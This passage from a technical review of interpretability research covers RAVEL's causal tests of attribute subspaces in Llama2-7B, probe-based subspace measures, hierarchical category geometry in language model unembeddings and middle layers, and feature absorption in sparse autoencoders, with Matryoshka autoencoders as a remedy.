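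Park and colleagues studied only the last layer, where the unembedding ties directions to words. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a test that works at any layer. Their dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. They tested Llama2-7B, using only entities and prompts for which it usually gave the right answer.

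Suppose a researcher thinks a certain subspace of the vector for "Paris" contains its country. The test works like this:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the vector at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run it on a prompt that asks for the country of Paris, but replace the part of the vector in the subspace with the part from Tokyo. The answer should change to Japan.
3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French.

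The cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the new value. The isolation score is the share in which another attribute keeps its old value, averaged over all the other attributes. The overall score is the average of the two.

The methods differ in how they find the subspace. Principal component analysis (PCA) and sparse autoencoders find features without labels, and a classifier then selects the ones that predict the attribute. An adversarial probe is trained to find the subspace whose removal makes the attribute hardest to predict. Differential binary masking (DBM) and distributed alignment search (DAS) are trained directly on the replacement task. DBM selects individual coordinates, while DAS learns a subspace that can point in any direction. Huang and colleagues added multi-task versions of both, which are also trained to leave other attributes unchanged.

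| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task DBM | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a method that left the model unchanged would score just under 50 by preserving nearly every attribute and changing none. Neither of the methods that find features without labels clearly beat that score.

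Results were better for cities. When tested on cities not seen in training, DAS changed the model's answer about the country 84 percent of the time but preserved the other attributes only 30 percent of the time. Multi-task DAS changed the country answer 66 percent of the time and preserved the other attributes 83 percent of the time. The model therefore keeps a city's country partly separate from its other attributes, but a method trained only to change the country won't find the separate part.

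No supervised method could separate some pairs of attributes, especially country and language, and latitude and longitude. Language and continent could be separated. The model may store a city's country and language in overlapping directions, or its later layers may infer the language from the country. In the second case, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language. The isolation score penalises both cases, although the second would be a sensible inference rather than a tangled representation.

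The method also often failed on entities outside its training set. Multi-task DAS changed the model's answer about a new city's continent 69 percent of the time, but its answer about a new Nobel laureate's birth year only 2 percent of the time. A linear probe identified the birth year of only 1 percent of new laureates at the layer Huang and colleagues used. The model could give these dates correctly, so it may store them in a form that differs from person to person, or at other tokens or layers.

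The subspaces were also much larger than a single direction. Multi-task DAS could do well with about 4 percent of the vector's dimensions, but for most attributes the best subspaces had 512 or 2,048 dimensions out of 4,096. Larger subspaces generally changed the target attribute more reliably but also disturbed the other attributes more.

Separation increased with depth. For the country attribute, isolation rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, halfway through the model, where the overall score was highest. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes the RAVEL task, similarly reported that replacing the whole vector did not separate the attributes, while DAS found a meaningful signal in the middle layers. *SAEBench* (2025) adapted the task to compare sparse autoencoders.

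### What a subspace contains and what it leaves behind

RAVEL relies on the model's generated answers, so it doesn't suit models that fill in blanks or process speech. Naowarat and colleagues use linear classifiers instead. Given a subspace that is supposed to hold one concept, such as gender, they make four measurements:

- Retention is the accuracy with which a classifier can predict gender from the subspace.
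- Leakage is the accuracy with which it can predict gender from everything outside the subspace.
- Purity is the error in predicting a second concept, such as profession, from the subspace.
- Interference is the error in predicting profession once the gender subspace is gone.

A good subspace has high retention and purity and low leakage and interference. Naowarat and colleagues applied this to BERT's vectors for short biographies, labelled with two genders and 28 professions. They compared five ways of finding a subspace, including ordinary logistic regression and LEACE, a method designed to erase a concept. The results for these two, in percent, were:

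| Subspace | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender | Ideal | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession | Ideal | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

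Logistic regression found a subspace of BERT's representations that predicts gender almost perfectly, but removing it barely reduced the accuracy with which gender could be predicted. BERT evidently stores gender redundantly, so there is no single "gender direction". This helps explain why removing what a probe has found often does little damage. It is also a problem for studies that use probes to compare the geometry of concepts, since another probe that worked just as well might give different angles between them.

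The result also depends on which concept the subspace represents. Neither method's gender subspace contained usable information about profession, but both profession subspaces contained information about gender. Removing LEACE's profession subspace raised the error in predicting gender from 0.9 to 15.1 percent. A subspace for two genders is too small to hold much else, whereas one for 28 professions can easily include gender, particularly if some professions are mostly male or mostly female in the data.

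In HuBERT, a speech model, the subspaces for speech sounds and for speakers interfered little with each other. But a speaker subspace estimated from 40 voices had a retention of only 49 percent on 40 new voices, compared with 80 percent for the whole vector. Using 1,172 voices and 500 of the 768 dimensions raised retention to 77 percent and cut leakage to 7 percent, but a classifier could then identify speech sounds from the speaker subspace with only 30 percent error. Like the attributes in RAVEL, speaker identity was hard to capture completely without including other information.

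### Dividing the space without labels

All these methods start from a concept that a person has chosen. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead divides the whole activation space into subspaces without any labels. It looks for a division in which each activation has a close neighbour within every subspace.

An example with 50 objects in ten colours and ten shapes shows why this could work. Nearly every object shares its colour with another and its shape with another, but most have no match in both. Nearest neighbours within each subspace are therefore closer if one subspace holds colour and the other holds shape than if both subspaces mix them.

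This method relies on the way data clusters. For the independent normal factors in the 45-degree example, every rotation would give the same neighbour distances, so the method could not choose among them. The paper reports that its subspaces were interpretable and consistent "most of the time", but that the division was not fine enough. A person could not change just one concept in a subspace that still holds several.

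### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. If a model placed the days of the week along a line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, even though Monday follows Sunday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days and the months in circles, much like the circles for position and colour in Higgins and colleagues' grid example. The paper reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Saturday.

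One can't split the circle into two independent features, because each coordinate limits the values of the other. The coordinates have positive total correlation even though together they represent only one concept. The paper therefore revises the superposition hypothesis to allow multidimensional features.

The same paper argues that the circles represent time as continuous, so that points between two days also have a meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines this claim. Weekdays in ordinary text appear to fall between the seven main points, but this could be because the surrounding text shifts all the days in the same way. To test this, the researchers took tens of thousands of web excerpts that ended in a weekday and swapped in each of the other days, leaving the preceding text unchanged. The paper's title suggests seven separate directions instead of a continuous circle. Even so,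 putting seven days in a cyclic order would take at least two dimensions.

### When concepts appear during training

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked 12 properties, such as part of speech and named-entity type, during the training of two Pythia models. At each of 19 checkpoints, they used a probe to find a subspace for each property. They measured how much of the gradient of the next-token loss lay in that subspace, compared with a random subspace of the same size, and subtracted the same measurement for a probe trained on random labels. A high value means small changes within the property's subspace have an unusually large effect on the loss.

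For the properties with discrete labels, this measure mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step training run. Its first peak came before the probe's accuracy improved fastest for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger one. But when Wang and colleagues used the step at which half of the measure's total had accumulated, instead of the first peak, that step came before the fastest improvement for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model.

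The experiment compares each property with the loss, not with the other properties, so it doesn't show when a model starts to keep two of them apart. One could find out by running the RAVEL test at successive checkpoints and recording when the isolation score rises.

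## Do language models encode "is a kind of" relations in their geometry?

Unlike gender and language, "bird" and "animal" aren't causally separable, since nothing can be a bird without being an animal. A model can't fully separate them, but it could represent them so that steering towards "animal" doesn't favour birds over mammals. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) worked out what this would require of a model's final layer, then checked whether two language models met those requirements.

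### Why "animal" should be perpendicular to "bird minus mammal"

Park and colleagues treat a category as the set of words that belong to it, so the words for mammals are a subset of the words for animals. They centre and whiten the unembeddings, as in the causal inner product described earlier, which gives a vector $g(y)$ for each word $y$. Adding a vector $\ell$ to the context's final vector changes the logit of $y$ by $\ell\cdot g(y)$.

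A vector for "animal" must make animal words more likely relative to other words without changing the odds between any two animal words. Otherwise it would represent a mixture of "animal" and something more specific. The odds of "dog" against "eagle" stay the same only if both words have the same dot product with the vector, so every animal word must have the same dot product. By a similar argument, all other words must share a lower dot product, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero.

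This also gives each category's vector a natural length, at which its dot product with any member equals its own squared length. One can then add and subtract categories. Imagine a model with three dimensions, in which the vector for "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "mammal" is (1, 1, 0) and "bird" is (1, 0, 1):

| Word | $g(y)$ | Change in logit after adding "animal" | After adding "mammal" | After adding "bird" minus "mammal" |
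|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| eagle | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| sandwich | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Bird" minus "mammal" is (0, −1, 1), which is perpendicular to "animal". Park and colleagues prove that this must happen whenever such vectors exist:

1. The difference $\ell_{mammal} - \ell_{animal}$ has one dot product with all mammal words, another with all other animal words, and zero with everything else. It therefore represents the contrast between mammals and other animals.
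2. Adding $\ell_{animal}$ must not affect this contrast. Under the causal inner product, which matches steering vectors to differences between words, the two vectors must be perpendicular: $\ell_{animal}\cdot(\ell_{mammal}-\ell_{animal}) = 0$.
3. The same is true for birds. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $\ell_{animal}\cdot(\ell_{bird}-\ell_{mammal}) = 0$.

A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, forms a polytope, a shape with one corner for each alternative. If the model can assign any probabilities to the alternatives, the shape is a simplex: a triangle for three alternatives, a tetrahedron for four. If the three vectors lay on one line, moving along it to make fish more likely would also change the odds of bird against mammal. By the theorem, the triangle is perpendicular to the vector for "animal".

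The theorem doesn't show that any model has vectors like these. Park and colleagues thought training was unlikely to produce them exactly, and expected the dot products to scatter around the ideal values.

### WordNet categories in Gemma-2B

WordNet is a database of English that links each meaning of a word to more general meanings. For each category, Park and colleagues collected all the words below it in WordNet, with their plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a model with 2,048-dimensional vectors.

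To estimate a category's vector, they used a version of linear discriminant analysis. It looks for a direction along which the category's words have a high average but vary little:

$$\ell_w = (u_w\cdot m_w)\,u_w, \qquad u_w = \frac{\Sigma_w^{\dagger}m_w}{\|\Sigma_w^{\dagger}m_w\|},$$

where $m_w$ is the average of the words' vectors, $\Sigma_w$ is their covariance and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse.

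In the most convincing test, Park and colleagues fitted each vector to 70 percent of a category's words and measured the projections of the held-out words. A member of the category should score 1 and a non-member 0. For most categories, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. As a control, they shuffled the unembeddings among the words and refitted the vectors. The held-out words then scored about 0, so the original result depends on what the words mean.

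The vectors of related categories were also similar. In the three-dimensional example, "mammal" and "bird" have a cosine of 1/2 because they share the "animal" component. In Gemma, the cosines followed the distances in WordNet. After shuffling, sibling categories no longer had similar vectors. Parent and child categories still did, but only because those categories shared words.

Park and colleagues tested the theorem itself by checking whether $\ell_{parent}$ is perpendicular to $\ell_{child}-\ell_{parent}$. The cosines between these vectors were close to zero for nouns and verbs in Gemma-2B, and results were largely similar for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B. The cosines were not close to zero in Gemma's unwhitened vectors.

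### Random word lists produce similar pictures

The objection in *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, the LessWrong post mentioned earlier, rests on this dependence on whitening. The post responds to a workshop version of the paper and does not discuss the shuffled control. It repeats the plots that illustrate the theorem, using the original code with different words. Five nonsense categories, with members such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", looked as perpendicular as the animal categories and also formed simplices. The animal categories gave the same pictures when random, untrained unembeddings replaced Gemma's.

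If a model has at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular to each other. The post shows that the theorem's equations then hold for any hierarchy, even a made-up one. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all its vectors perpendicular. But random directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the equations should still hold approximately. The simplices are even less surprising, because any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line.

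The post also counts it as a failure that words for joy scattered around zero on the "sadness" axis, when opposites should presumably have opposite signs. This part of the objection is weaker, because under Park and colleagues' definition every word outside the category should score zero, and joy is not a kind of sadness. They represent the contrast between joy and sadness as the difference between the two vectors, which does separate them.

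### What the shuffled control protects

A parent category's vector can be perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's simply because the two categories share words. Park and colleagues give the example of a child category containing "dog", "sandwich" and "running", whose parent also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Suppose that the six words have perpendicular vectors of length 1 and that each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The parent's squared length is 6/36 = 1/6, and its dot product with the child is 3/18 = 1/6. The parent is therefore perpendicular to the child minus the parent, even though the categories are meaningless. The shuffled data also gave cosines near zero when Park and colleagues used all the words.

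They then fitted each category to a separate random 70 percent of its words, so that a child's words were no longer a subset of its parent's. The cosines stayed near zero for the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. Sampling explains this drop, since the expected cosine is about −0.24 when the vectors are averages of unrelated words and the parent has twice as many words as the child. The parent's vector then depends heavily on which words were sampled. The real cosines stay near zero because a category's words share a component that is present in any sample.

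This control is therefore good evidence that categories have stable directions, which the held-out words had already shown, but weaker evidence for the perpendicular arrangement. If a parent's vector is the average of its words, the differences between its children's vectors and its own must cancel out, so their dot products with the parent average zero whatever the words mean. Averaging doesn't guarantee that each child's dot product is close to zero, so the small deviations of individual children are the informative result.

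Another baseline replaced each parent with a random category and gave cosines far from zero, but this has little bearing on the objection. If the vectors for the child and the random parent are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the child minus the parent is −0.71. Perpendicular categories therefore fail this test automatically, and passing it mainly requires the child's vector to overlap with its parent's.

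Neither the pictures of polytopes nor the steering results have a shuffled control. In one steering experiment, moving from "plant" towards "animal" raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, while the average change for reptiles relative to mammals was −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.2 across pairs of words, so the odds of a particular reptile against a particular mammal could easily change by a factor of three. The vectors also came from the same words used to measure the effect. The estimator sets the average projection of those words to exactly 1, so a large effect on them was expected.

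### An explanation from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that this geometry doesn't require any special mechanism for hierarchies. They begin with word2vec, an older and much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, using only which words appear near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ close together, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be their individual frequencies. The dot products of word2vec's vectors approximate

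$$M_{ij} = \frac{2(P_{ij}-P_iP_j)}{P_{ij}+P_iP_j},$$

which is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and never more than 2.

Nava and Wyart counted words in English Wikipedia and found that the average of $M$ fell roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet links $d$ between two words. Their fitted curve is $f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$. Consider a tree in which organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish:

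| Links apart | Example | $f(d)$ | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | animal, bird | 0.572 | 1.80 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 |
| 3 | plant, bird | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 4 | tree, bird | 0.014 | 1.01 |

The values come from the curve, and particular pairs of words can differ a great deal from it.

### Why broad splits come first

The curve determines a seven-by-seven table of dot products for the words in the tree. Each eigenvector of this table is an axis that gives every word a number, and its eigenvalue measures how far the word vectors extend along that axis.

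Take the axis that gives "flower" the value 1, "tree" the value −1 and every other word zero. "Flower" and "tree" are equally far from each of the other words, so their contributions to those words cancel. What remains for "flower" is

$$f(0) - f(2) = 1.967 - 0.166 = 1.80,$$

which is the eigenvalue. The split between birds and fish has the same one.

For the split between plants and animals, give "plant" the value $p$ and "flower" and "tree" the value $q$. The animal words get the opposite values, and "organism" gets zero. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ must satisfy

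$$\lambda p = [f(0)-f(2)]\,p + 2[f(1)-f(3)]\,q = 1.80p + 1.05q,$$
$$\lambda q = [f(1)-f(3)]\,p + [f(0)+f(2)-2f(4)]\,q = 0.52p + 2.11q.$$

The larger solution is $\lambda = 2.71$, with $p$ about 1.15 times $q$, so the broad split is stronger than either finer one. This happens because related words on the same side, such as "plant" and "flower", reinforce each other. Broad distinctions were stronger for a similar reason in the linear networks that learned about sparrows and oaks.

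The largest eigenvalue, 3.47, has an axis that gives all seven words the same sign, so it doesn't separate the branches. The remaining three, at 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06, mainly contrast general words with specific ones. Nava and Wyart prove that the order of the main splits doesn't depend on the exact curve. In any complete binary tree where $M$ is positive and falls with distance, a split's leading eigenvalue is at least as large as that of any split below it.

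The same table reproduces Park and colleagues' geometry. "Bird" and "fish" are equally far from "animal", so by symmetry the vector for "animal" is exactly perpendicular to the difference between their vectors. If we instead represent the animal category by the average of its three words, the cosine between this average and the vector for "bird" minus the average is −0.04, so the two are nearly perpendicular. The construction uses neither steering nor a language model.

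### Testing the order of the splits

For a larger test, Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees under each of 21 general words. They kept only words that were single tokens in Gemma and that had one clearly preferred meaning. In each tree, they compared the leading axes predicted by the curve with those of the actual word vectors. They compared the axes as a group, because the flower–tree and bird–fish splits have equal eigenvalues, and any rotation of those two axes would fit the theory equally well. The score for the top $k$ axes is

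$$\frac{1}{k}\|U_k^\top V_k\|_F^2,$$

where the columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the actual and predicted axes. It is 1 if they span the same space and $k/15$ on average for random axes.

The word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's unembeddings both matched the predictions much better than shuffled vectors did. The match was also better than in a stricter baseline that only rearranged the words within each tree. Nava and Wyart got similar results from Gemma vectors that they had centred but not whitened, so the whitening objection doesn't apply to this finding. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but still better than chance.

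They also repeated Park and colleagues' test with vectors built from the fitted curve alone. When they used separate 70 percent samples, the cosines between parents and the steps to their children were again close to zero, though more spread out than Gemma's.

### Categories in the middle layers

Unembeddings are fixed vectors for single tokens, so these studies can't say how a model represents "Babe Ruth" while it reads a sentence. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied the intermediate layers of two Llama and two Qwen3 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their data covered locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. They call their method linear hierarchical encoding. For Llama 3.1 8B, it works like this:

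1. Give the model a prompt that asks for the category of an item, such as "Osaka". Record the vector at the item's last token in layer 12, and the average vector for the tokens of the answer, "Japan", in layer 21.
2. Approximate the computation between them with a linear map, $R(s) = Ws + b$. The matrix $W$ is the average, over eight examples, of the derivatives of the later vector with respect to the earlier one. Each domain and each level of the hierarchy has its own map.
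3. Use an approximate inverse of the map to carry the vector for "Japan" back to layer 12. After averaging over examples, this gives a direction for "part of Japan".
4. Assign each test item to the category whose direction has the largest dot product with the item's vector.

To test whether the directions affect the model's answers, Sakata and colleagues subtracted one category's direction from the item's vector in every layer and added the direction of another category. They counted the intervention as a success if the new category became more probable than the old one. They trained the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, for example training on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on places in Asia and Africa.

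They compared their method with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, and with directions made by averaging the vectors of a category's members. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels, were:

| Domain | Accuracy | Accuracy, SVM | Accuracy, averaging | Intervention success | Success, SVM | Success, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
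| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The SVM even had an advantage, since its training data included some of the test items. It needed them because it can't predict categories that are absent from its training data.

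These figures cover only items that the model categorized correctly in a multiple-choice question. Sakata and colleagues removed the rest, which for Llama 3.1 8B included more than half of the most specific research topics. They also used these same two scores to choose the layers and the size of the inverse map, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

The domains also involve different relations. Osaka is part of Japan, and Babe Ruth is an individual baseball player. The organisms are the clearest case of "is a kind of". Llama 3.2 3B did better on organisms than the 8-billion-parameter model, with an accuracy of 0.89 and a success rate of 0.63. In Qwen3 14B, interventions on organisms succeeded only 12 percent of the time.

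Each level has its own map, so high accuracy doesn't show that the levels are consistent with each other. Llama 3.1 8B's vector for "dolphin" was mapped correctly to Cetacea at one level but incorrectly to fish at the next. In Park and colleagues' geometry, the vector for Cetacea would contain the vector for "mammal" as a component. Sakata and colleagues didn't test for this structure.

### Do different hierarchies share a format?

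Accuracy and intervention success were both highest when the inverse map used about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of the 3,072 to 5,120 in these models. Sakata and colleagues conclude that hierarchical information occupies a subspace of roughly this size. They may be right, but inverting a matrix also magnifies directions that the original map shrinks almost to zero, similar to what happened with the unpenalised probe for birth years. Leaving out these directions would probably help even if they contained some information about the hierarchy.

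The subspaces seem largely specific to each domain. A map trained on one domain often identified categories in another fairly well, but interventions based on it succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. The subspaces also overlapped less between domains than within them.

Sakata and colleagues nonetheless argue that hierarchies in different domains have a similar shape. They used persistent homology, which describes a set of points by the clusters and loops that form as one connects points that are farther and farther apart. The average difference between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns sampled from ordinary text. However, the hierarchical points were averages that had gone through the inverse map and been rescaled to the same length, whereas the nouns' vectors came straight from the model. This processing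 alone could have made the hierarchical domains look alike. A fairer baseline would apply the same steps to a relation that isn't hierarchical, such as which instrument a musician plays.

### Presence, cause and use

The evidence that language models represent categories is strong, because category directions generalize to held-out words in the final layer and to unseen branches in the middle layers. It is less clear that categories and their subcategories are arranged in perpendicular steps. No one has shown this for the middle layers, where Park and colleagues' whitening method doesn't apply.

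Co-occurrence is a plausible cause of this geometry, and more than plausible for word2vec, which learns from nothing else. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful but doesn't arise because it is useful. For language models, that conclusion goes beyond their evidence, and they acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet cover how transformers train. A direct test would be to train small models on artificial text in which "is a kind of" relations and co-occurrence imply different trees, then see which tree the unembeddings match.

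The interventions show that category directions can change a model's answer when it is asked for the category. But people mostly use categories to infer other things, for example that an unfamiliar bird probably lays eggs. These studies don't test whether a model's category vectors contribute to such inferences. One could test this by changing an invented creature's category from bird to mammal inside the model, then asking whether the creature lays eggs.

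## Do sparse autoencoders recover separate and hierarchical features?

Researchers need a list of categories, such as WordNet's, to look for category vectors. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions from a model's activations alone, and people then interpret each entry by reading the texts that activate it. If the entries matched the concepts that the model uses, they would provide the list of factors that text lacks. Researchers could also use them to find which concepts are special cases of others, provided that the dictionary kept both the general concept and the specific one.

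### How a sparse autoencoder works

For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes a list of non-negative numbers $f$, and the decoder uses them to rebuild $x$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one dictionary entry, and $f_i$ is how strongly that entry is active. The dictionary usually has many more entries than $x$ has coordinates. Training minimises

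$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total activation. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. Some designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of nonzero activations. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each vector, and BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per vector across a batch.

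Sparse autoencoders assume that each feature is a single direction, that a model adds features together, and that only a few are active at once (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025, *The Geometry of Concepts*).

The last assumption might identify features that independence alone cannot. Suppose two independent features have perpendicular directions, and each is present with strength 1 in 10 percent of texts. A dictionary with one entry per feature has a summed activation of 1 when one feature is present and 2 when both are, which averages 0.20 per text. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees needs three entries, because activations can't be negative. It uses two of them, each at 0.71, for a text with one feature, and one at 1.41 for a text with both. Its average is 0.27, so the penalty favours the original features. If each feature were present in more than about 59 percent of texts, the rotated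 dictionary would have the lower penalty. If the features were normally distributed, as in the earlier example of this rotation, the penalty would not favour either dictionary.

The penalty can favour entries that mix features even when the features are rare. A larger dictionary could add an entry halfway between the two directions, reducing the summed activation from 2 to 1.41 for texts with both features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls this feature composition and gives the example of an entry for "red triangle" in place of separate entries for "red" and "triangle".

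### When one concept implies another

The problem is worse for hierarchies, because a specific concept never occurs without the general one. Let "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions $a$ and $d$ of length 1. A text about a dog has the activation $a + d$, and a text about some other animal has an activation that includes $a$.

With separate entries for $a$ and $d$, a text about a dog has two active entries and a summed activation of 2. If the dog entry instead points along $(a+d)/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct $a + d$ by itself, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$. The reconstruction is just as accurate and the penalty is lower, as long as the animal entry is inactive. The animal entry can be kept inactive by setting its encoder weights to $a - d$, whose dot product with $a + d$ is zero. It then looks like a detector for animals but doesn't respond to dogs.

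Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. They prove that it lowers the loss by considering a dictionary in which the dog entry points along $d + \delta a$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is perfect throughout. They don't fix the lengths of the directions, so their summed activation for a dog text is $2-\delta$, which falls to 1. With lengths fixed at 1, it is

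$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41, so their conclusion still holds.

The dictionary still encodes the fact that dogs are animals, because the merged dog entry contains the animal vector. This matches Park and colleagues' geometry, in which the vector for a specific category contains the vector for the general one. But someone who uses the animal entry to find texts about animals will miss the ones about dogs, and may never notice.

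Feature splitting, a milder problem, occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a general entry with several specific ones. An entry for mathematics might become entries for algebra and geometry. Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary with one entry for tokens that start with a capital "L" and another for tokens that start with a small "l". They don't consider this necessarily harmful, because a person can still find both entries and combine them.

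They demonstrated absorption in small autoencoders trained on four artificial features with known directions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the child's entry absorbed the parent's direction, while the entries for the other two features were unaffected. Absorption was partial when the child sometimes occurred without its parent. If this happened 5 percent of the time, the parent's entry had an activation of 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active entries across a batch, didn't prevent absorption, because representing two features with one entry lets another entry be active.

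### Absorption in real language models

Measuring absorption requires knowing when an entry should be active, so Chanin and colleagues chose a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a token. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that showed the first letters of two example words but left the first letter of a third word, such as "dog", blank. They recorded the activation at the third word, then compared linear probes for each letter with the entries of Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 entries each.

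No autoencoder's entries identified first letters as well as the probes did. For example, in one autoencoder trained on activations from the model's layer 3, entry 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with "s", but it is inactive on "short". Entry 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for "s", about a fifth of entry 6510's, but its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's direction.

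Removing entry 1085 affected the model's answer far more than removing any other entry. After Chanin and colleagues took the probe's direction out of the entry, removing the rest had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" entry contained the information about the first letter and that the model used it.

Their absorption rate is an automatic measure of how often this happens. For each letter, they find the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the letter's main entries. A token counts as absorbed if one other entry has by far the largest effect on the answer and points at least slightly along the probe's direction. The rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

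Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including ones trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active entries. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases where several entries absorb a feature together or where the main entry is only weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point attention has moved the information to another token.

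Spelling may not be typical, however. The word "short" always starts with "s", so the child feature never occurs without its parent, and the toy autoencoders showed the most absorption under this condition. Absorption might be weaker for broader concepts, such as a topic that usually, but not always, comes with a particular tone.

### Training several dictionaries at once

Bussmann and colleagues tried to prevent absorption with Matryoshka autoencoders, which they named after Russian nesting dolls. They put the entries in order and require the first $m$ to reconstruct the activation without the rest, for several values of $m$. Leaving out a small auxiliary term, the loss is

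$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\|x-\hat x_{1:m}\|^2,$$

where $\hat x_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ entries. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the animal entry but no dog entry. For a text about a dog, its squared error is 2 if the animal entry is inactive and 1 if the entry is active at strength 1. The animal entry therefore has to respond to dogs, even though a later entry could have covered for it.

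They trained these autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 entries in five nested dictionaries, the smallest of which had 2,048. With an average of 40 active entries per token, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Entries needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

This is a large improvement for a small loss of accuracy, though training took about 50 percent longer. The method also seems to reduce composition. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, smaller autoencoder to rebuild the entries' directions from shared parts. It explained 55 percent of the variance in those directions for the largest BatchTopK dictionary and 42 percent for the largest Matryoshka dictionary.

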